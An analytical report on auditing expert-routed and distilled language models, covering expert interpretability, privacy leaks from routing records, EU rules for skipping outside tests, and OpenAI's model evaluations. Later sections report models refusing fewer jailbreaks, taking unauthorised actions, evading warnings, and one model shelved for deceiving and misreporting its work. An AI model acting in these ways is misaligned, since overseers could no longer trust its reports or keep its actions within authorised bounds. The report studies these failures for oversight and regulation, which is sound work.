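Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, compared neurons inside experts with neurons in dense models. Using 58 concepts and 12 models, they tested whether a simple classifier could detect a concept from the activation of a single neuron. In expert-routed models, the best neuron was often nearly enough, while dense models usually needed several. Neurons also matched single concepts more cleanly in models that activate a smaller share of their experts. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialize in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language.

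The comparison somewhat favours expert-routed models. For each concept, the researchers picked the best expert in the whole model, which gave them far more candidates than a dense model, which has only one network per layer. They also scored only tokens that the router had sent to that expert.

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, studied when the router selects an expert. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to break a model's activations into features that each ideally represent one idea. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted its selection and assigned each to one of about 50 groups by meaning. An expert selected for only one kind of content would have all 20 in one group, while 20 features chosen at random would span about 16.6 groups. Experts' features spanned 11.3 groups on average in GPT-OSS-20B and 10.8 in OLMoE. One expert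 responded both to instructions in C and C++ code and to herbs and spices.

Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons why one expert may handle several subjects. Subjects that rarely appear together can share an expert without interfering with each other, and load balancing spreads text on any one subject over many experts.

They then tested whether a description in words could predict when an expert runs. One language model wrote the description from sample passages, and another used it to make predictions about new passages. The score is

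$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $P$ is the share of predicted activations that are correct and $R$ is the share of actual activations that the predictions include.

| Basis of the description | GPT-OSS-20B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens the expert processes most often | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Passages where the expert has most effect (Herbst and colleagues' method) | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Learned features (RouterInterp) | 0.49 | 0.60 |

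Learned features clearly help, but the descriptions remain poor. In GPT-OSS-20B, over half of the predicted activations were wrong. Herbst and colleagues report scores above 0.8 for most experts, but their test is easier. Always predicting that the expert runs gives a score of $2b/(1+b)$, where $b$ is the share of passages that activate it. This score is 0.67 on their test, where $b$ is 50%, and 0.26 on the test used by Lasy and colleagues, where $b$ is 15%.

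The two accounts are partly compatible. An expert could have one neuron for closing brackets and another for recipes, each with a clear function. A routing record would show that the expert ran, but not which neuron was active. By the same reasoning, Lasy and colleagues argue that the refusal experts Fayyaz and colleagues found may do many other things, even though switching them off shows that they contribute to refusals.

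Sequences of experts across layers may be easier to interpret than single experts. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) found that some sequences mostly handle punctuation, people's names or expressions of time, but these functions have little to do with safety. Developers could also design a model to be interpretable from the start, as Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) did in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*. They report that their model is easier to interpret than sparse autoencoder features, but they compare its quality with that of GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

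None of this work covers a model as large as R1. Lasy and colleagues tested no model above about 20 billion parameters and none with shared experts, which R1 has.

### What access each method needs

| Method | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary test prompts | The interface |
| RouteScan | Thread counts for each request, plus labelled examples from the same system |
| Comparing routes for refusals and answers | Router scores for each token, and a way to force a reply |
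| Describing experts | Internal activations, so in practice the weights |
| Switching experts off | The weights, or the provider's help |

An outside auditor of a closed model usually has access only to the interface, perhaps with some safeguards switched off. The interface returns text and sometimes token probabilities, so every method below the table's first row depends on the provider's cooperation.

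RouteScan requires less than the methods below it in the table, but it depends on the provider reporting the counts honestly. A provider could leave out awkward requests or send counts from another model. To check for this, a regulator could send its own prompts through the public service and compare the reported counts with those from a controlled run, allowing for small differences in routing between runs. The provider would also have to separate the counts of users whose prompts share a batch.

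A provider can already read the prompts, so it could run a text classifier and send the regulator the scores. Sharing routing counts instead lets the regulator choose and retrain the classifier itself.

### What the records reveal about users

Per-token routing records are almost as sensitive as the conversation itself. Nuriyev and Kulp trained a decoder on 100 million tokens of web text paired with their routes through GPT-OSS-20B. On new text, it recovered 91.2% of tokens exactly from the expert selections alone. The decoder used selections from all 24 layers and passages of 32 tokens, so the result may not extend to partial records or longer text. Nuriyev and Kulp advise providers to protect such records as carefully as the text, so an auditor who requests them instead of the conversations does little to protect users' privacy.

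Routing totals for a whole prompt, like those in RouteScan, reveal less than per-token records. Lv and colleagues tried to reconstruct invented medical prompts from such totals and recovered none of the names, dates or conditions exactly. This is only moderately reassuring, because a stronger decoder might do better. The protection also comes from adding up many tokens, so the totals for a one-token prompt are the same as its per-token record.

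Long prompts have a different problem, since their expert totals can reveal the subject. *CipherGenome* (2026) reports that, in a DNA model, expert totals over 1,024 tokens identified which of 16 groups of organisms a sequence came from with 54.9% accuracy, compared with 6.25% by chance. In the medical test, totals weakly indicated whether a prompt concerned cancer, with an AUC of 0.746 on unfamiliar types of prompt. If RouteScan works partly by recognising subjects, some of this leakage is unavoidable.

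The records can also expose a company's training data. *When Routing Reveals Membership* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack that tries to identify which documents a company used to fine-tune a model. Adding each document's average routing to an attack that used the model's output probabilities improved it in all nine combinations of model and data. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the attack with routing added identified 2.7 to 9.4 percentage points more of the training documents. Records of which experts ran, without their scores, worked about as well.

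Adding noise to the records reduces this risk but makes them less useful to an auditor. In one of Tan and colleagues' tests on OLMoE, noise cut the attack's gain from 8.4 points to 1.6, but the correlation between the noisy records and the real ones fell to 0.59.

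## What rules and company policies let a developer assume

In the European Union, a developer may sometimes skip outside tests of a new model because it resembles one that has already passed. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) set out the conditions in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which is voluntary and helps companies show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter applies only to the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk.

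### The EU test for a similarly safe model

A company compares its new model with a "safe reference model", separately for each systemic risk. Every company that signs must consider at least four such risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A model can be the reference for one of them if it meets three conditions:

1. Its developer put it on the market before the chapter appeared in July 2025. Otherwise, the developer must have completed a full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and given its report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models.
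2. The company has sufficient visibility into the model's architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances (such as access to tools) and safety mitigations.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risks are unacceptable.

A company automatically meets the second condition for models it developed itself. For anyone else's model, it needs all the information that a full assessment would require, including the parameters. A company that distils another developer's closed model through a public interface therefore can't use that model as its reference.

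The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for that risk if it meets three further conditions:

1. The company foresees no materially different scenario in which the model could cause the harm.
2. On relevant light-weight benchmarks, which must be at least state of the art, its scores are all lower than or equal to the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
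3. There are no known differences in architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances or safety mitigations that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

The company must also allow a safety margin for measurement errors and missing information.

A hypothetical student scores lower than its teacher on every benchmark but refuses only 50% of harmful biology requests, compared with the teacher's 95%. The same company made both models and has fully assessed the teacher, so the teacher qualifies as the reference.

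It is debatable whether the student meets the first condition. The teacher's risk scenarios probably involve an attacker who knows how to jailbreak a model, but almost anyone could get an answer from the student by asking a few times. The company might call that a new scenario or just an easier version of the old one.

The student meets the second condition if the benchmarks measure dangerous capabilities. On a literal reading of the condition, the student would also meet it on a refusal benchmark, because it scores lower there too. That can't be the intention, and signatories agree to interpret the Code in light of its purpose.

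The student is most likely to fail the third condition. Refusing is a propensity, and the Code lists training a model to refuse as an example of a safety mitigation, so the company must weigh the lost refusals against the lost capability. Suppose the teacher answers 5% of harmful requests and the student answers 50%, and that 40% of the teacher's answers would help an attacker but only 10% of the student's would. The teacher then gives useful help on 2% of harmful requests ($0.05 \times 0.4$) and the student on 5% ($0.5 \times 0.1$), which makes the student more dangerous even though it is less capable. If only 2% of the student's answers were useful, it would give useful help on 1% of harmful requests and could pass.

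Evidence that students often refuse less than their teachers gives a company reasonable grounds to expect a difference, even if it never measured refusals. Claiming that it knows of no difference is therefore a poor defence.

If the student passes, the company doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators before release, give them free access afterwards or publish a summary of its report on the model. If the student passes for every identified risk, the company can also skip the report's six-monthly updates. These exemptions remove outside checks on the company's own comparison, though it must still complete its own assessment before release and justify the student's status to the AI Office.

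The comparison can also stretch over several generations. The conditions don't appear to stop a similarly safe model from becoming the reference for the next one, and each step may include a minor gain in capability. Ten gains of 2% compound to about 22%. If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

### How the EU counts training compute

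Many student models fall outside the chapter because the EU sorts models largely by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The main source on how to count these operations is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). In its summary, the Commission puts the threshold for a general-purpose model at $10^{23}$ operations. The threshold for systemic risk is $10^{25}$, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The guidelines aren't binding, but Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that they will guide enforcement.

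PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that a model's total compute includes the compute used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. The answers that a teacher model generates for its student are synthetic data, so the compute used to generate them counts towards the student's total.

In an annex, the European Commission (2025) offers one method of estimating compute from the hardware and another from the model's architecture. The usual estimate of the second kind is

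$$C_{\text{train}} \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of active parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Each active parameter takes about two operations per token when the model reads text, and about four more when training works out how to adjust it. A teacher that only writes text needs just the first two, so generating $D$ tokens costs about $2ND$.

Consider two models with R1's total of 671 billion parameters, each trained on a hypothetical 15 trillion tokens:

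| Model | Active parameters | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 671 billion | $6.0 \times 10^{25}$ |
| Expert-routed, like R1 | 37 billion | $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ |

The dense model's training compute is six times the threshold for systemic risk, while the expert-routed model's is only a third of the threshold and would need about 45 trillion training tokens to cross it. Some difference is fair, since a dense model of that size would probably be more capable. But developers use expert routing to get more capability from each operation, so the operation count probably understates what an expert-routed model can do. The Act defines systemic risk by capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and uses compute only as a proxy for those capabilities.

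The result for a student depends mostly on how much text the teacher generates. The table shows two hypothetical students of a teacher with 37 billion active parameters. The second resembles R1's largest student, assuming DeepSeek's 800,000 samples averaged 5,000 tokens and R1 generated them all.

| Student | Training | Writing the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, from scratch, on 2 trillion tokens | $9.6 \times 10^{22}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{23}$ | $2.4 \times 10^{23}$ |
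| 70 billion parameters, fine-tuned twice on 4 billion tokens | $3.4 \times 10^{21}$ | $3.0 \times 10^{20}$ | $3.7 \times 10^{21}$ |

The first student qualifies as a general-purpose model under the guidelines only because the compute the teacher used to generate text counts toward the total. These sums leave out rejected answers and the teacher's own training, which would add another $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations. PPC Land's account, in which the total covers compute that contributes directly to updating the model's parameters, seems to exclude the teacher's training.

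The second student started from another company's model, so a different rule applies. A company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If the 70-billion-parameter original had also trained on 15 trillion tokens, it would have used $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, and a third of that is more than 500 times what the distillation used. artificialintelligenceact.eu also gives a fixed threshold for general-purpose models of a third of $10^{23}$ operations, which is still nine times what the distillation used.

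A company that crosses the threshold usually has duties only for its own changes, such as documenting the data it added. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the company takes on all the systemic-risk duties.

The compute threshold is a poor guide to how much a model has changed. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that fine-tuning has quickly altered the capabilities of open models with modest data and far less than a third of the original training compute. A student model like those distilled from R1 can therefore gain skills and lose its tendency to refuse harmful requests without anyone acquiring a duty to assess it as a new model.

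### What OpenAI tests again

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models in the same family as its flagship GPT-6 Astra, and tested both itself. An appendix to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the results, which show how much models in the same family can differ. The table gives the share of jailbreak attempts that each model refused when tested without the filters OpenAI uses in its service.

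| Subject | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cyberattacks | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

Astra's and Luna's results on severe biological requests differed by 25 points, so it would have been wrong to assume that Astra's results applied to Luna. OpenAI's ordinary refusal test for biology would have revealed little of this difference, because the three models safely handled 99.8%, 99.8% and 98.5% of the severe requests in that test.

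The differences don't follow size or price either. Luna, the cheapest of the three, resisted cyber jailbreaks better than Sol, although OpenAI suspects that some of Luna's good scores come from refusing too much. In another test, agents could find a message board that other agents apparently used. In the runs where they found it, Sol took a specified unauthorised action 11% of the time, while Astra and Luna never did.

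OpenAI doesn't reuse all of its monitors either. It trains and tunes its activation probes separately for each model.

OpenAI did let Luna skip the Critical-level tests in biology, because it scored below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on all of the High-level ones. The levels come from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on dangerous capabilities, and Critical is the more serious. OpenAI's reason for skipping the tests resembles the second EU condition, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the reference model. It assumes that a model that does worse on the High tests will also do worse on the Critical ones.

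| Critical test | Threshold | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging of a virus shell | 0.600 | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.534 |
| Protein function | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.273 |
| Coronavirus entry into cells | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.463 |
| Co-evolution of phages and plasmids (lower is better) | 9.40 | 11.35 | 12.58 | 12.9 |

No model comes closest to the threshold on all four tests, so a model's rank on one set of tests does not reliably predict its rank on another. The exemption is still reasonable, because Luna would have to clearly outperform all three of these models to reach any threshold.

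OpenAI also left Luna out of its tests of whether a model can control its written reasoning when instructed to, citing its past practice. For reasoning of similar length, Luna's sibling models Astra and Sol succeeded in 60.9% and 23.2% of cases, respectively, but those figures don't indicate where Luna would fall.

OpenAI says only that it trained Sol and Luna with the same types of data and training as Astra. The training sections don't mention distillation or experts, so an outsider can't tell whether Luna was distilled from Astra or whether it has any expert routing to test. The AI Office should know more, because the EU Code requires companies to report each model's architecture and training method and explain how they differ from those of their other models.

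OpenAI assesses updates as well as new models. Its *GPT-5.6 August update* reports that the company reassessed new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna and kept their existing safeguards. Some products kept using the July versions under the same names, so a customer who looks up a result has to check which month's version it applies to. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a separate card published in October, covers updated versions of those models and has sections on refusals, jailbreaks and alignment.

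### GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol

A failed test, like a passed one, leaves open whether the result applies to a related model. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreporting what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol a day after the announcement.

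The names suggest that one is a smaller copy of the other, but OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* presents the new model as an upgrade to GPT-6 Sol. That doesn't settle whether any Astra model wrote its training data. The case for releasing it has to rest on its own tests, some of which appear in Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra*:

| Test (lower is better) | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
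|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in a computer-use safety test | 17.4% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| Attempts to get round a warning | 64.4% | 23.5% | 17.4% |

Digital Trends calls the model in the last column "Astra", presumably meaning the released GPT-6 Astra and not the shelved one. The most important comparison, between GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Astra, is missing.

OpenAI tested the new model for the kinds of fault that sank GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper AI model with near-flagship performance*, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.1 Sol was open about a broken search tool, respected explicit restrictions and avoided unauthorised outcomes more often than GPT-6 Sol, and that it never tried to bypass an automated safety reviewer. These results are good evidence of improvement, but GPT-6.1 Sol still has a problem with limits, since it tries to get round warnings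 in nearly a quarter of test cases.

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Sol's cybersecurity capability below Critical and GPT-6 Astra's at Critical. It also says GPT-6 Sol's successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, nearly matches GPT-6 Astra at coding tasks, so GPT-6 Sol's rating would be a weak basis for assuming that GPT-6.1 Sol is below Critical.

Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI plans to keep the shelved model's base for further reinforcement learning. If OpenAI also trained a new model from that base on the shelved model's answers, the two models would share a starting point, which is when hidden traits pass most easily from teacher to student.

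### The cost of testing every variant

Developers have a good case for reusing evaluation results. Between August and mid-November 2026, OpenAI released or updated at least eleven models, ending with the two in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The EU Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations. At that rate, one team testing the eleven models one after another would need 220 business days, most of a working year, for less than four months of releases. Testing can also require a lot of computing. One part of OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in GPT-6 Astra used about 200,000 processor-hours, or 23 years on a single processor.

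Samwald and colleagues accept this argument up to a point. Under the Code, companies need not repeat assessments that are still appropriate to a model's risks, and their effort should be proportionate to those risks. But a company needs some evidence about the new model to know whether an old result is still appropriate, and the evidence that takes the least work to collect is often the most useful. The 25-point gap between Astra and Luna came from a fixed set of prompts, which OpenAI can run on each new model with a small fraction of the work needed for a new search for jailbreaks. The case for skipping tests to save effort is much stronger for long capability tests, especially when a student has already done far worse than its teacher on shorter ones.
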